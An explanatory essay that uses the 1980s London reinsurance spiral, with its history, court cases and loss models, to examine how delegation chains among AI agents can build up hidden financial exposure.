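# How chains of delegation can hide accumulated risk among interacting AI agents

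## What is delegated between AI agents, and what does it mean for risk to accumulate?

In a delegation chain, a person or an AI agent passes a task to an agent, which may pass parts of it to others. Developers build these chains to handle jobs too large or too varied for a single agent. Passing on a task may also give the receiving agent permission to take actions with outside effects, such as paying money or deleting records, and those actions could cause losses. The possible losses along a chain can add up to a large total even when each one is small.

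Insurers have long dealt with a similar problem. They routinely pass on part of the risk they take, and in the 1980s firms in the London market passed the same losses around among themselves. Many people working there did not understand the process well, and some firms misjudged how much they stood to lose. Insurers call this episode the LMX spiral, after the London Market Excess of Loss business in which it happened. Nobody appears to have published a comparison between the spiral and chains of AI agents, so the likeness needs testing before anyone relies on it. Testing it requires terms from both computing and insurance.

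### An agent and its chain

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an agent as a large language model inside software that runs a loop. The system plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the result and repeats. A program that sends one prompt to a model, or runs through fixed steps, has no such loop and is not an agent in this sense. "Plans" here means that the system produces output that would count as planning if a person had written it, and implies nothing about understanding or intent.

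In an invented case, a customer complains to an online shop about two wrong charges, one for an order that went through twice and one for a subscription the customer had cancelled. The shop's customer-service agent first requests the order record. This request is a tool call, in which the model outputs an instruction, and the surrounding software carries it out in the shop's database and returns the result to the model as new input. The record confirms the duplicate, so the agent calls a refund tool, which returns £40 to the customer's card. A separate payments company handles the subscription, so the service agent passes the case to that company's billing agent. The billing agent starts a sub-agent (a further agent that works on one part of the task and reports back) to search the subscription history, and then credits the customer with £60.

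*Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on the security of delegation, formally defines a delegation chain as an ordered list p₀, p₁, …, pₙ, where p₀ is the human at the start and every later member received its authority from the one before. An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose authority it acts. The shop is the service agent's principal, and the payments company is the billing agent's. From the shop's point of view, the billing agent is therefore what Reid and colleagues call a "counterparty agent".

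Most customer-facing systems are simpler than this. When the same researchers consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026, they found that such systems tended to work by discrete hand-offs. A router agent sends the query and all of its original context to a specialist agent, and often only one agent is active at a time. Firms rarely connected agents to each other on purpose, except in coding, where one agent starts others to work on sub-tasks in parallel. The consultations covered only a selection of firms in a fast-moving market, but they suggest that the shop in the example is ahead of common practice. The shop could still end up with interacting agents without choosing to, because a customer who sends a personal agent to the help desk brings in an agent that the shop does not govern.

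### Delegating work and delegating authority

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegation involves assigning responsibility and authority as well as splitting a job into parts. Authority is the permission to take actions with outside effects, such as paying, disclosing, deleting or deploying. The billing agent delegates work when it asks its sub-agent to look through a copy of the subscription history, and it also delegates authority if it hands over the login used to credit customers' accounts.

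*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) bases a model of risk on this separation. In its example, a coding agent told to repair a live service starts child agents to diagnose the fault and draft a patch, and these may start specialists of their own. Most of them work in a sandbox, where controls outside the agent prevent it from causing the harm in question, for example by giving it a copy of the code and no network connection. At some point one branch asks for a secret key or for permission to deploy the patch. Until then the branches have used little but computing time. From then on, each descendant with authority adds another possible path to irreversible harm. The number of agents at work can therefore overstate or understate the risk, since a hundred sandboxed agents may expose their owner to less risk than one agent that can deploy.

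The boundary depends on which harm is being considered. Wang points out that if reading sensitive data would itself be the disaster, reading it already requires authority. The sub-agent in the shop example cannot pay anyone, but it may still be able to do damage if the subscription history includes card numbers.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) divides authority into permissions, grants and approvals. A permission covers one specific operation. A grant delegates part of a user's authority to an agent for a task, under stated conditions. An approval is a person's explicit confirmation of a sensitive step. The presence of a tool doesn't imply any of these. The refund tool may accept a request for £5,000 even though the shop never meant its agent to make one. Permission at one boundary also doesn't carry over to the next. The service agent may be allowed to read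 a customer's order history without being allowed to send it to the payments company.

Grants of authority also differ in breadth. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) treats delegation as a contractual relation between a human and an agent, which may then pass some of its authority to another agent. The broadest grant lets the agent speak for the human without constraint. A conditional grant holds only in certain circumstances, such as when the customer is in the European Union.

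A common safeguard is to narrow the scope of permissions each time one agent delegates to another. In *Bounded Agents*, each agent in the chain gets only those permissions that its predecessor held and that its own role requires. This stops a sub-agent from doing anything its parent could not do, but it does not by itself limit what several sub-agents can do together. If an agent that may pay out up to £100 gives the same permission to five sub-agents, none of them has more authority than the parent had, but together they can pay out £500. *Bounded Agents* therefore also limits the cumulative effect of the whole chain.

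Narrowing can also fail in practice. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses "authority drift" for cases where the permission in force at the tool has become broader, longer-lasting or harder to attribute than the one first granted. The shop may have meant only "settle this customer's complaint today", but the request may reach the payments system under a standing login that can credit any account at any time.

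Authority creates exposure, which is the loss a party would suffer or cause if a given event happened. The shop's exposure to one mistaken use of the refund tool is the largest refund the tool will pay. Exposure also depends on whether anyone can undo the action. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email with sending one, and list making financial trades and deleting a database among the acts that call for stricter control.

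### How insurers pass on a loss

An insurer promises to pay for a customer's loss, and its capital limits how much it can promise. Large risks therefore need many insurers. Several may each take a share of the same risk at the outset, and each may then buy insurance of its own. The glossary in the British tax authority's *Lloyd's Manual* defines a direct insurer as the immediate insurer of a risk, and a reinsurer as one that accepts risk from another insurer or reinsurer. Reinsurance bought by a reinsurer is called retrocession, and the firm that sells it is a retrocessionaire.

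Excess-of-loss reinsurance is the kind of cover that matters most here. The buyer keeps the first part of any loss, called its retention, and the reinsurer pays the part above that amount, up to a limit. Insurers usually buy this cover in layers. The *Lloyd's Manual* gives the example of a layer of "£40,000 excess of £10,000", which covers the part of a claim between £10,000 and £50,000. If the loss is £30,000, the buyer pays £10,000 and the reinsurer pays £20,000. If the loss is £70,000, the reinsurer pays the full £40,000. The buyer pays the first £10,000 and, unless it has another layer above this one, the last £20,000 as well. Excess-of-loss cover therefore protects a firm against only the middle part of a loss, and how well it does so depends on whether the firm guessed correctly how large a loss could be.

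When several firms pass a risk along a chain, their gross and net losses can differ. A firm's gross loss is everything that others claim from it, and its net loss is what it bears after its own recoveries. The economist A. D. Bain illustrates the difference with a short chain in *Insurance Spirals and the Lloyd's Market*. The insurers grant cover of 100, keep the first 50 and reinsure the rest. The reinsurers keep 25 and pass the other 25 on to retrocessionaires, who keep all of it. A loss of 100 then passes through the chain as follows.

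| Party | Claims received (gross) | Recovered from the next party | Borne (net) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Reinsurers | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Retrocessionaires | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Total | 175 | 75 | 100 |

Gross claims total 175, although only 100 has been lost. The extra 75 comes from repeated counting, because the upper 50 appears in the books of both insurers and reinsurers, and the top 25 also appears in the retrocessionaires' books. Smaller losses produce less repeated counting. The insurers bear all of a loss of 40, so gross and net are both 40. A loss of 80 leads to claims of 80 on the insurers, 30 on the reinsurers and 5 on the retrocessionaires, which makes 115 gross, while net losses still total 80. For any loss L up to 100, total gross claims equal L, plus any part of L above 50, plus any part above 75.

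In this chain, each firm ends up with the loss it meant to keep, and the inflated gross total is harmless to anyone who knows how it arose. Bain's one condition is that no insurer takes part at more than one stage.

### Accumulation, and how it stays hidden

Swiss Re's *Glossary* defines accumulation risk as the risk that arises when many individual risks correlate in such a way that a single event will affect many or all of them. The standard example is a windstorm that damages ten thousand insured houses. In chains of agents, separate exposures can also matter together when they draw on one limit, even without a common cause. Accumulation here therefore means the build-up of separate exposures that one event or one shared limit ties together. This build-up can go unnoticed in three ways.

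Sometimes nobody adds up the cost of separate actions. Suppose the shop wants a person to look at any complaint that costs more than £100. Its service agent refunds £40 and sends a £50 voucher, and the billing agent credits £60. Each payment is below the threshold, but together they cost £150. Each company may have a good trace, the record of messages, tool calls and results that shows who did what for whom, but neither trace shows the total. Reid and colleagues list this scattering of information across agents, with no single record of the whole, among the conditions that make failures more likely. Commercial interest can make it worse. Tomašev and colleagues observe that when A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A may have no contract that lets it monitor C, and B may not want A to know who its supplier is. Technical faults also add to the total. Zhou and Zhang note that a retry can repeat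 an operation whose outcome is unknown, so a lost confirmation might lead to a second refund.

A firm can also add up the individual risks correctly but misjudge how they combine. Say the service agent handles 2,000 complaints a day and has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly refunding £40 on each. If the errors are independent, the shop loses about £800 a day and will hardly ever see more than 40 wrong refunds. Now suppose the errors have one cause, such as a reworded refund policy that the model misreads in every conversation, and this has a 1 per cent chance of happening on any day. The average loss is still £800 a day, but it now comes from rare days that cost £80,000 each. Insurers can make the same mistake when they decide how much reinsurance to buy. As Bain explains, they estimate a probable maximum loss, and for a diversified set of policies they put it far below the total insured because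 they don't expect all the policies to produce claims at once. If that happens, the firm uses up its reinsurance and bears the remaining losses itself. Among agents, the common cause might be a defect that all branches share, and Wang shows that such a defect keeps the total risk above a minimum level, however reliable each branch is otherwise. Tomašev and colleagues expect failures to become more correlated as delegators rely on too narrow a range of agents.

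The remaining possibility is that an exposure returns to a party that thought it had passed it on. Bain explains this with two pairs of retrocessions. If European and Japanese reinsurers exchange some of their domestic windstorm risk, both sides gain, because storms in the two places are independent. If the Japanese firms instead pass part of the European risk back to Europe, a European storm hits the European reinsurers once through their original customers and again through Japan. In an invented example, a European reinsurer receives claims of 100, keeps 20 and recovers 80 from a Japanese firm that had passed half of that risk back to the European reinsurer. The European reinsurer's books show a net exposure of 20, but it bears 60 once the other 40 returns, leaving aside any further round of claims.

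The *Lloyd's Manual* defines a spiral by this outcome, as repeated reinsurance among firms that "end up indirectly reinsuring themselves". The error lies in the recoveries a firm subtracts, some of which it will have to fund itself, so adding up its own contracts more carefully would not reveal it. The firm would need to know what contracts other firms have made with each other, which Bain judges was hardly practicable in the retrocession market. The shop could face a small version of this problem if it believed that the payments company bore the cost of mistaken credits, while a clause in their agreement let the company charge that cost back to the shop.

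When AI agents hand work and authority to other agents and tools, can they build up exposure that is as hard to see as it was for many of the London reinsurers? If so, what monitoring and limits would keep the total exposure known and bounded?

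## What went wrong in the London reinsurance market?

### The Names and their agents

Much of the spiral took place at Lloyd's of London, which is a marketplace rather than an insurer. In the 1980s its capital came from private individuals called Names. They joined groups called syndicates, but each Name traded separately and had unlimited liability for an agreed share of the claims. A bad year could therefore cost a Name far more than the original stake.

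Names generally left the insuring to specialists. A members' agent advised each Name which syndicates to join. A managing agent ran each syndicate and employed its underwriter, who decided which risks to accept and at what price. Until 1990 many Names had no contract with the managing agent, because the members' agent had appointed it on their behalf. For Names who worked outside the market, the members' agent could be the only source of information, as Bell points out in a legal study of the episode, *The London Market Excess of Loss Spiral* (2014).

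The brokers who arranged the cover earned around 10 per cent of the premium on each successive placement, according to Insurance Law Monthly's *Allocation and the 'LMX spiral'*, so they gained whenever a reinsurer passed a risk on. Insurance companies outside Lloyd's also took part in the spiral, in roughly the same numbers as the syndicates.

### A market that reinsured itself

After membership declined in the late 1960s, Lloyd's lowered its wealth requirement for new members, and applicants could meet it with a bank guarantee secured on their home. Membership rose from 6,001 in 1970 to 34,218 in 1989. The new capital increased competition and pushed prices down, and many underwriters turned to excess-of-loss reinsurance, which had made good profits over several years with few disasters. Between 1983 and 1988, Lloyd's total premium income grew by 61 per cent, while its excess-of-loss premium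 income grew by 201 per cent. The premiums that syndicates paid to reinsure with each other rose from £547 million in 1985 to £1,275 million in 1990.

Underwriters took on these risks believing they could always reinsure them. They bought this reinsurance mostly from other London underwriters, who wanted cover of their own. Because the number of firms was limited, some eventually reinsured their own reinsurers. They often could not tell, because many contracts covered a firm's "whole account", or entire portfolio. An underwriter who signed such a contract did not see the individual risks it covered, so could not recognise one that their own syndicate had already insured and passed on.

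Claims had circulated in this way at least since Hurricane Betsy in 1965, but few major losses reached the market between then and August 1983, when Hurricane Alicia struck the United States. The Alicia claims went round for years, though at the time only well-informed underwriters knew that a spiral existed. Insurers can usually work out the cost of a hurricane within months. A working party of actuaries, whose 1988 report Bell summarises, compared how two reinsurers' losses from Alicia developed. One had no retrocession business. It knew 82 per cent of its loss by the end of 1983, and its estimate soon settled. The other was a leading reinsurer in the London excess-of-loss market. Its loss grew to ten times the end-1983 figure by the end of 1984, 24 times by the end of 1985 and 40 times by the end of 1987. Two firms cannot represent a whole market, but the second case shows that a reinsurer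 could pay claims from one storm for four years and still not know the total.

### The catastrophes of 1987 to 1990

Underwriters had assumed that about five major catastrophes would reach their market every 25 years, but six came in little more than two years. In the table below, the three storm figures are insured losses in 2012 prices, from Bell. The other losses are in prices of the time, and the Phillips Petroleum figure includes both physical damage and lost business. The shares borne by Lloyd's are estimates that Bain collects in *Insurance Spirals and the London Market*, the published version of his paper.

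| Event | Date | Size of loss | Share borne by Lloyd's |
|---|---|---|---|
| North European storm | October 1987 | $6.3 billion | 31% |
| Piper Alpha oil platform | July 1988 | $1.4 billion | 55% |
| Exxon Valdez oil spill | March 1989 | over $1 billion | not given |
| Hurricane Hugo | September 1989 | $8.5 billion | 36% |
| Phillips Petroleum plant, Texas | October 1989 | $1.4 billion | not given |
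| North European storm | January 1990 | $8.2 billion | 36% |

Bad luck played a part. The actuary Harold Clarke, counting only losses above $500 million, put the chance of a year worse than 1988 at 1 in 20, worse than 1989 at 1 in 125, and worse than 1990 at 1 in 47. But the weather does not explain why so much of the cost fell on Lloyd's. An independent estimate in the mid-1980s had put Lloyd's likely share of the losses from a major American storm at only 15.1 per cent, and its share of the losses from Hurricane Hugo was more than twice that. The comparison is rough, since Hugo also hit several Caribbean islands, but it supports Bain's view that the spiral had drawn extra risk into London.

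Piper Alpha is the clearest example of how the spiral multiplied claims from a single loss. On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed the North Sea oil platform and killed 167 men. The insured loss was large for a man-made disaster but well below that of a major storm. Reinsurers then made 43,000 claims on 11,500 excess-of-loss policies, and by Bell's account the gross total may have reached $15 billion. That fits the evidence given to Mr Justice Phillips, the judge in the main lawsuits. MacKenzie's *The Lloyd's Litigation* (1996) quotes him as putting gross claims at about ten times the original loss. The repeated claims did not increase the total loss to insurers as a group, but they used up each firm's cover, and the loss fell on the firms whose cover ran out first.

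They also created a shortage of cash. New rules required syndicates to pay claims within 7 days, but their own reinsurers normally took about 28 days to pay them. Some syndicates borrowed, and by October 1989 the worst hit were asking their Names for more money. The price of marine excess-of-loss cover rose by as much as 300 per cent after Piper Alpha, but underwriters kept their retentions very low, and some took the market's survival as proof that it was resilient. This was easier to believe because Lloyd's syndicates had three years to settle the results of each year. The full effect of the catastrophes became clear only in 1991.

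### Who paid

Reinsurance concentrated most of the Lloyd's losses in a few syndicates, although its purpose is to spread large losses among many firms. Of 87 syndicates that specialised in this business or wrote a substantial amount of it, the 14 with the worst results lost £197 million in 1988, or 91 per cent of the group's total. In 1989 the worst 14 lost £952 million, or 81 per cent.

Chatset, an independent analyst of Lloyd's, estimated that certain syndicates lost about £3.5 billion on this kind of business between 1989 and 1992. Lloyd's as a whole lost about £8 billion between 1988 and 1992, but much of that came from old policies covering asbestos and pollution, so the spiral caused only part of the losses. It still caused severe losses for individual Names. In one marine syndicate that Bell describes, a Name with a £40,000 share would have lost at least £126,000 for 1988 and at least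 £174,000 for 1989. The wider crisis bankrupted about 4,000 Names.

### Five causes

Bain traces the spiral to five features of the London market, two of which kept claims circulating. First, London underwriters placed very little of their retrocession outside London, and foreign reinsurers that accepted some often reinsured it back in London. An actuary who later modelled the spiral for a court assumed that 95 per cent of reinsurance layers stayed entirely inside it, and that firms in the spiral covered 90 per cent of each remaining layer. Second, many underwriters kept very small retentions, so even a moderate loss soon exceeded them, and almost all of the excess went back into the market as new claims.

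The third cause was that underwriters misjudged their probable maximum loss, which they used to decide how much reinsurance to buy. A committee of inquiry that Lloyd's appointed in 1992 under Sir David Walker concluded that an underwriter could be certain only of a contract's retention, limit and premium. The standard questionnaire for pricing the business covered mainly premium income, and Lloyd's also used premium income to supervise its syndicates. Premium is a poor guide to exposure when prices are falling, because a syndicate can collect less money while promising to pay more.

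Bain's fourth cause is that some underwriters bought too little reinsurance even for the exposure they knew about. Some accepted more business after arranging their own cover, because the rates looked attractive or because their reinsurers expected business in return. Others capped their spending on reinsurance. Underinsured firms ran out of cover early and had to keep losses that better-protected firms could still pass on.

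The fifth cause was price. In ordinary excess-of-loss business, a high layer costs less than a low one because only a very large loss will reach it. The London market still priced layers this way even though circulating claims could push a fairly small loss into the top layers. Some underwriters regarded those layers as "virtually risk-free". At a rate of 2 per cent, which was not unusual for them, an underwriter who wanted £1 million of premium had to take on £50 million of exposure. Low prices also encouraged reinsurers elsewhere to send risks to London.

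Bain calls these proximate causes, and the Walker committee's account of how people were paid helps explain why those causes lasted. Underwriters and managing agents could raise their premium income quickly, since claims on high layers usually arrived years later. Members' agents earned more when they placed more of their Names' capital with syndicates, and brokers earned commission on each contract. The volume could keep growing without any of them intending harm.

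### What the underwriters knew

A few specialists understood the danger before the worst losses. John Emney, a leading underwriter, gave a talk on the strange behaviour of the Alicia claims in the week of the October 1987 storm. Richard Outhwaite, another leading underwriter, described the risks of the spiral at a conference in April 1988, three months before Piper Alpha. Emney also suggested a remedy in 1988, which London never adopted. Early on, each reinsurer would estimate its total exposure to a catastrophe, add a fixed percentage, and notify every reinsurer whose layer the loss might reach. The estimates would have been imprecise, but they would have given the market early warning of a loss's likely size.

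Most others knew much less. Bell dates general awareness of the spiral to 1988 or 1989, and even then people found it hard to measure. In 1990 the Dutch group NRG paid £140 million for Victory, a London reinsurer heavily involved in the spiral, after actuaries and accountants examined its reserves. Those reserves were about £24 million, but losses on the part of the business that included the spiral came to £360 million. When NRG sued its advisers, the court found that, with one exception, they had met the professional standards of the time, because people in the market still had such an imperfect understanding of the spiral.

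Many Names alleged that brokers and underwriters had passed risks around to generate commission at the Names' expense. The Walker committee reported in June 1992 that it had found no fraud or conspiracy, and that ordinary commercial pressures could explain the growth of the spiral, but it criticised careless underwriting and weak supervision. The committee looked only at Lloyd's, although companies outside Lloyd's wrote much of the business, and it worked from poor records. Even so, Names dropped their allegations of fraud over the spiral after the report. A separate fraud case over asbestos and environmental claims failed in 2000 (Insurance Journal, 2001).

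Claims of negligence did much better. In October 1994, 3,095 Names who had claimed £630 million won the leading case against the agents responsible for the Gooda Walker syndicates, which specialised in spiral business. According to The Independent's *Law Report* (1994), Phillips held that an underwriter in this field had to plan how much exposure to run, monitor it and buy reinsurance to match. The Gooda Walker underwriters had relied on past experience, although catastrophes follow no regular pattern. Phillips called the resulting exposure "unintended, unplanned and unjustified by any proper analysis of risk". One syndicate had lost £332.5 million by the end of 1993, according to Coyle's *A key round to the names* (1994). Phillips also rejected the argument that low standards across the market excused one firm's low standards.

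In 1995 another group of Names won a similar case over the Feltrim syndicates, in which Phillips observed that many underwriters had believed in a protection that was "largely illusory". But neither group had argued that writing spiral business was negligent in itself, and some underwriters had done well from it. An underwriter who understood the mispricing could accept low layers at a good premium, reinsure on cheap high layers, and keep the difference at little or no risk. Phillips inferred that Tony Berry, whose marine syndicate made a profit every year from 1983 to 1998, had done this. Berry, who took no part in the trial, later told Bell that he had never used the technique and owed his results to careful underwriting.

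Sources disagree about whether care alone could have prevented the losses. Phillips set a standard that a competent underwriter could meet. Bell argues that the spiral was unreasonable business in itself, because it made the normal tools for judging a risk unreliable even for the best underwriters. These views can both be right, because what worked for a single firm could not work for the whole market. A careful firm could protect itself by buying more cover than its competitors. But as Bain explains, the market as a whole could absorb only the amounts its members had chosen to keep, and any loss above that had to exceed somebody's cover. Phillips accepted part of this point when he said the market would have looked radically different if everyone in it had been competent.

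Not all the Names who won in court could collect their full awards, because the damages exceeded what the agents and their liability insurers could pay. The courts let the first groups to win judgment take the available money. In 1996 about 95 per cent of Names accepted a settlement under which a new company, Equitas, took over their old liabilities.

### Proving losses that nobody could trace

Equitas also inherited claims that were still circulating among reinsurers, and two sets of them turned out to contain mistakes. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the market had combined the loss of 15 Kuwait Airways aircraft with that of a British Airways aircraft, which the Court of Appeal ruled in 2003 was a separate event. In 2005 the same court confirmed that the original insurance for the Exxon Valdez did not cover the cost of cleaning up the oil. By then reinsurers had been combining incorrect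 amounts with correct ones for years, and each error could have pushed the losses under a later contract past its retention too early, so they stopped paying. The Kuwait aviation losses had entered the spiral at $343 million and had produced gross claims of as much as $6 billion by 2000.

In *Equitas v R&Q*, a 2009 test case over 26 reinsurance contracts, the reinsurer R&Q argued that Equitas had to prove its claims syndicate by syndicate and contract by contract. Nobody could still reconstruct the path of each claim, even with the database of 54,000 reinsurance policies that Equitas had built when it began work, so Equitas offered an actuarial model instead. As the law firm HFW explains in *LMX Spiral Claims* (2009), the model used actual market data to generate reinsurance programmes like those in the spiral, then followed the two losses through them. It allowed for claims that left the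 spiral, cover that ran out and reinsurers that failed. Discounts then removed the effect of the mistaken claims.

Mr Justice Gross accepted this evidence. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, he held that Equitas had to show only that its losses fell within the contracts its syndicates had written and the reinsurance they had bought, and did not have to prove every contract lower down. He thought the model was complex, expensive and imperfect, but a reasonable approximation for firms without extreme characteristics. Using the more cautious of the model's two scenarios, he found that 86.5 per cent of the Kuwait losses and 75 per cent of the Exxon Valdez losses were recoverable.

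The two sides then settled, which ruled out an appeal, as Bandurka, Hacker and Rushton note in *Placing The Blame*. Equitas had been able to build its model because it held the records of the Lloyd's syndicates, which made up roughly 40 per cent of the market. HFW doubted whether the insurance companies would have the means or the will to build one for their own claims.

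## How did circulating claims hide each insurer's true exposure?

A spiral needs only two firms, though the claims that Equitas could not trace had passed through hundreds. Stanard and Wacek's *The Spiral in the Catastrophe Retrocession Market* describes a hypothetical market of two companies, A and B. Each has sold $1 million of cover to outside customers. Each also reinsures the other for $1 million above a retention of $500,000, so each seems to have halved its maximum loss from one catastrophe.

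A catastrophe then costs each of them the full $1 million. The table shows the three rounds of claims that follow for A. B goes through the same rounds at the same time.

| Round | Claims on A | Recovered from B | Borne by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 (from customers) | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | $500,000 (from B) | $500,000 | 0 |
| 3 | $500,000 (from B) | 0 | $500,000 |
| Total | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

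After paying its customers, A keeps $500,000 of the loss and claims the other $500,000 from B. B does the same, so in the second round A receives a claim for $500,000. A has already used up its retention for this event, so it passes the whole claim back to B, which exhausts A's $1 million of cover. In the third round, A receives another claim for $500,000 and has to bear the loss itself.

A loss of $2 million has produced $4 million of gross claims, and each company still bears the $1 million it began with. Buying more cover from each other would not have helped. With $10 million of cover each, they would have passed the $500,000 back and forth 20 times and produced $22 million of gross claims, and each would still have had to keep its $500,000 in the end. A had bought $1 million of cover but had also sold B the same amount, which doubled A's own promises. The exchange brought in no new money,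 so it could not reduce their combined potential loss.

### How much leaves in each round

In the London market, part of each claim did leave the circle. To show the effect, Stanard and Wacek treat about 100 or more firms as a single group. The firms differ only in size, and all of them buy and sell the same mix of contracts. A loss of X₀ reaches the group from outside, and the group bears the first part of it, the retention R. Three shares determine how much of the rest circulates:

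- q is the share of every incoming claim that outside firms pay under quota-share reinsurance, which covers a fixed percentage of each claim.
- p is the share of the losses above the retention that the buyers of excess-of-loss cover keep for themselves.
- r is the share of the remaining excess-of-loss claims that goes to outside firms.

The outside firms do not reinsure with the group, so nothing they pay comes back to it.

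After the quota-share payment and the retention, (1 − q)X₀ − R remains. The group keeps a share p of this amount and claims the rest from reinsurers, and a share r of those claims goes outside. The amount that returns to the group as new claims is

X₁ = (1 − r)(1 − p)[(1 − q)X₀ − R].

The retention applies only once. In each later round, a fraction (1 − r)(1 − p)(1 − q) of the claims returns to the group. The fraction that leaves the spiral is the leakage factor,

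w = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − p)(1 − q).

Each round is then 1 − w times as large as the one before. Total gross claims on the group, G, are X₀ + X₁ + (1 − w)X₁ + (1 − w)²X₁ and so on, which adds up to

G = X₀ + X₁/w,

provided that w is above zero and the group's cover doesn't run out.

Suppose the group has no outside reinsurance (q = r = 0), a retention of $100 and a loss of $1,000. If it keeps 10 per cent in each round, X₁ is 90 per cent of $900, or $810, and gross claims come to $1,000 + $810/0.1 = $9,100. If it keeps only 1 per cent, X₁ is $891 and gross claims come to $90,100.

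Claims also circulate for longer when the leakage factor, w, is smaller. The amount in circulation halves about every 7 rounds when w is 10 per cent, but only every 69 rounds when w is 1 per cent. The size of the original loss does not affect this rate, because X₀ does not appear in the formula for w. Bell reports that the actuaries' working party of 1988 found something similar in its own model, where cutting a claim by more than half did little to shorten the spiral.

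According to Stanard and Wacek, firms commonly kept 10 per cent of the losses within their property catastrophe cover but none in the marine market. This helps to explain why claims from Piper Alpha, a marine loss, multiplied so many times.

### Where the loss ends up

However many claims circulate, the net losses add up to the original loss. Stanard and Wacek call this the "conservation of net losses". In both versions of the $1,000 example, the group bears the full $1,000 because it has no outside reinsurers. If q and r are each 5 per cent and p is 10 per cent, gross claims come to $4,871, but net losses still total $1,000, with the group bearing $553 and outside firms $447. The spiral creates no new loss, whereas in a tree of agents each additional agent with authority can increase the possible harm.

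The rule fixes the total but not who pays it. Outside firms can pay far more than their small shares suggest, because they pay again in every round. If q, r and p are all 1 per cent, outside firms bear $600 of the $1,000.

Stanard and Wacek also follow a $5 billion American catastrophe through a whole market, using invented but plausible contract terms. Gross claims at all levels come to $22 billion, 4.4 times the loss. Of the $5 billion, direct insurers bear $1.2 billion, their reinsurers $0.83 billion, the retrocessionaires in the spiral $1.17 billion and the retrocessionaires outside it $1.8 billion. Retrocessionaires together bear 59 per cent of the loss, although they have much less capital than the insurers and reinsurers below them. These proportions depend on the assumed terms. In 1986 the All-Industry Research Advisory Council, an American insurance body, estimated that retrocessionaires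 would bear 44 per cent of the losses from two $7 billion hurricanes.

All these figures assume that the group has enough cover for the claims to die out. Stanard and Wacek show that this happens only if

(1 − q)X₀ − R < wL,

where L is the total limit of the group's excess-of-loss cover. In the $1,000 example, $900 of the loss lies above the retention. The group therefore needs more than $9,000 of cover if w is 10 per cent, and more than $90,000 if w is 1 per cent. For companies A and B, w is zero, so no amount of cover would be enough. When the cover is too small, the remaining loss goes "out the top" and stays with the firms whose cover has run out.

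### One more million dollars

The firms in this group all have the same reinsurance programme, so they run out of cover together and share the remaining loss in proportion to their size. Real firms bought different amounts of cover, and Bain allows for this in his model. He illustrates the model with an oil rig insured for $1,200 million.

In the example, 200 insurers in the market each provide $6 million of the rig's cover. Each keeps the first $1 million of its loss and reinsures the other $5 million, so it seems to have limited its loss on the rig to $1 million. 100 outside reinsurers share the first $1.5 million of each reinsurance programme equally with the 200 insurers, but they accept none of the higher layers, for which the insurers reinsure one another.

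The insurers differ only in how much reinsurance they buy. Fifty lightly reinsured firms buy only $5 million of cover. The other 150, the heavily reinsured firms, buy another $5 million, and all 200 insurers sell equal shares of that extra cover. Bain's formulas then give these results, in millions of dollars.

| Insured loss | Total claims | Borne by each lightly reinsured firm | Borne by each heavily reinsured firm | Borne by each outside reinsurer |
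|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 300 | 600 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 301 | just over 1,300 | 1.02 | 1 | 1 |
| 550 | 2,300 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,200 | 2,950 | 9.25 | 4.25 | 1 |

The insurers' retentions absorb the first $200 million of losses. Between $200 million and $300 million, outside reinsurers pay a third of the reinsurance claims in each round, and the rest goes back to the insurers. The insurers pass these claims on again until the outside reinsurers have paid the whole $100 million. Each extra dollar of loss in this range adds four dollars of claims.

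The outside reinsurers reach their limit at $300 million. Another $1 million of loss comes to $5,000 for each of the 200 insurers, and no firm is left to absorb it. Each insurer passes on its $5,000 and receives another $5,000 in claims from the others. This happens about 700 times, until the lightly reinsured firms have each used up the last $3.5 million of their cover. Those rounds add $700 million to total claims, although the insured loss has risen by only $1 million.

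The lightly reinsured firms then bear every further dollar until the insured loss reaches $550 million, when each has lost $6 million. The first $1 million is the retention, $1.25 million is the part of the firm's own loss on the rig that it could not recover, and $3.75 million is claims from the heavily reinsured firms, which can still pass their losses on.

If the heavily reinsured firms had also bought only $5 million of cover, all 200 insurers would have run out of cover at the same time, and the same event would have cost each of them $2.25 million. The lightly reinsured firms therefore lose much more because other firms bought more cover, although they agreed to sell part of that extra cover. If the rig is a total loss, each lightly reinsured firm bears $9.25 million, more than the $6 million for which it insured the rig.

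The example also shows why the usual prices for high layers made no sense in a spiral. An insured loss of $301 million uses up all the cover between $1.5 million and $5 million in each firm's programme. A claim is therefore just as likely to fill the highest layer in that range as to reach the lowest, so the two layers should have had about the same premium.

### What a firm could learn from its own contracts

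A firm could calculate the most it might lose by adding all the limits it had sold and subtracting the cover it had bought. In Bain's example, each lightly reinsured firm has sold $6 million of cover on the rig and $8.25 million of reinsurance, and has bought $5 million of cover. The difference is $9.25 million, which is what the firm bears if the rig is a total loss. The same calculation correctly gives $1 million for companies A and B.

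This ceiling is what the firm would lose if one event triggered every contract in full and all its own reinsurers paid. An insurer with thousands of separate risks could never hold enough capital to pay every limit at once, so the ceiling is of little practical use to it. Underwriters relied on a probable maximum loss instead, but whole-account contracts hid which risks a single event could trigger together.

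The ceiling also doesn't show how much a firm would lose in a smaller event, or how likely that loss is. To find out, a lightly reinsured firm would need information that isn't in its own contracts. It would need to know how much of each claim the outside reinsurers would absorb and at what point they would stop, as well as the retentions and limits of the other 199 insurers, because these determine who runs out of cover first.

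Bain concludes that without this information, a reinsurer in a spiral cannot objectively estimate the chance of a claim. Splitting each contract among several firms made the information even harder to collect. Some major reinsurers refused to cover other firms' excess-of-loss reinsurance for this reason. Bain quotes a study group of actuaries who wrote in 1988 that underwriters in such a market could no longer quantify their exposure.

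The Walker committee similarly found, in a passage Bell quotes, that "transparency virtually disappeared" and that nobody had a practical way to tell how large an original loss had to be to trigger a given contract. Bell adds that even a contract's stated retention was misleading, because circulating claims used it up much faster than underwriters expected.

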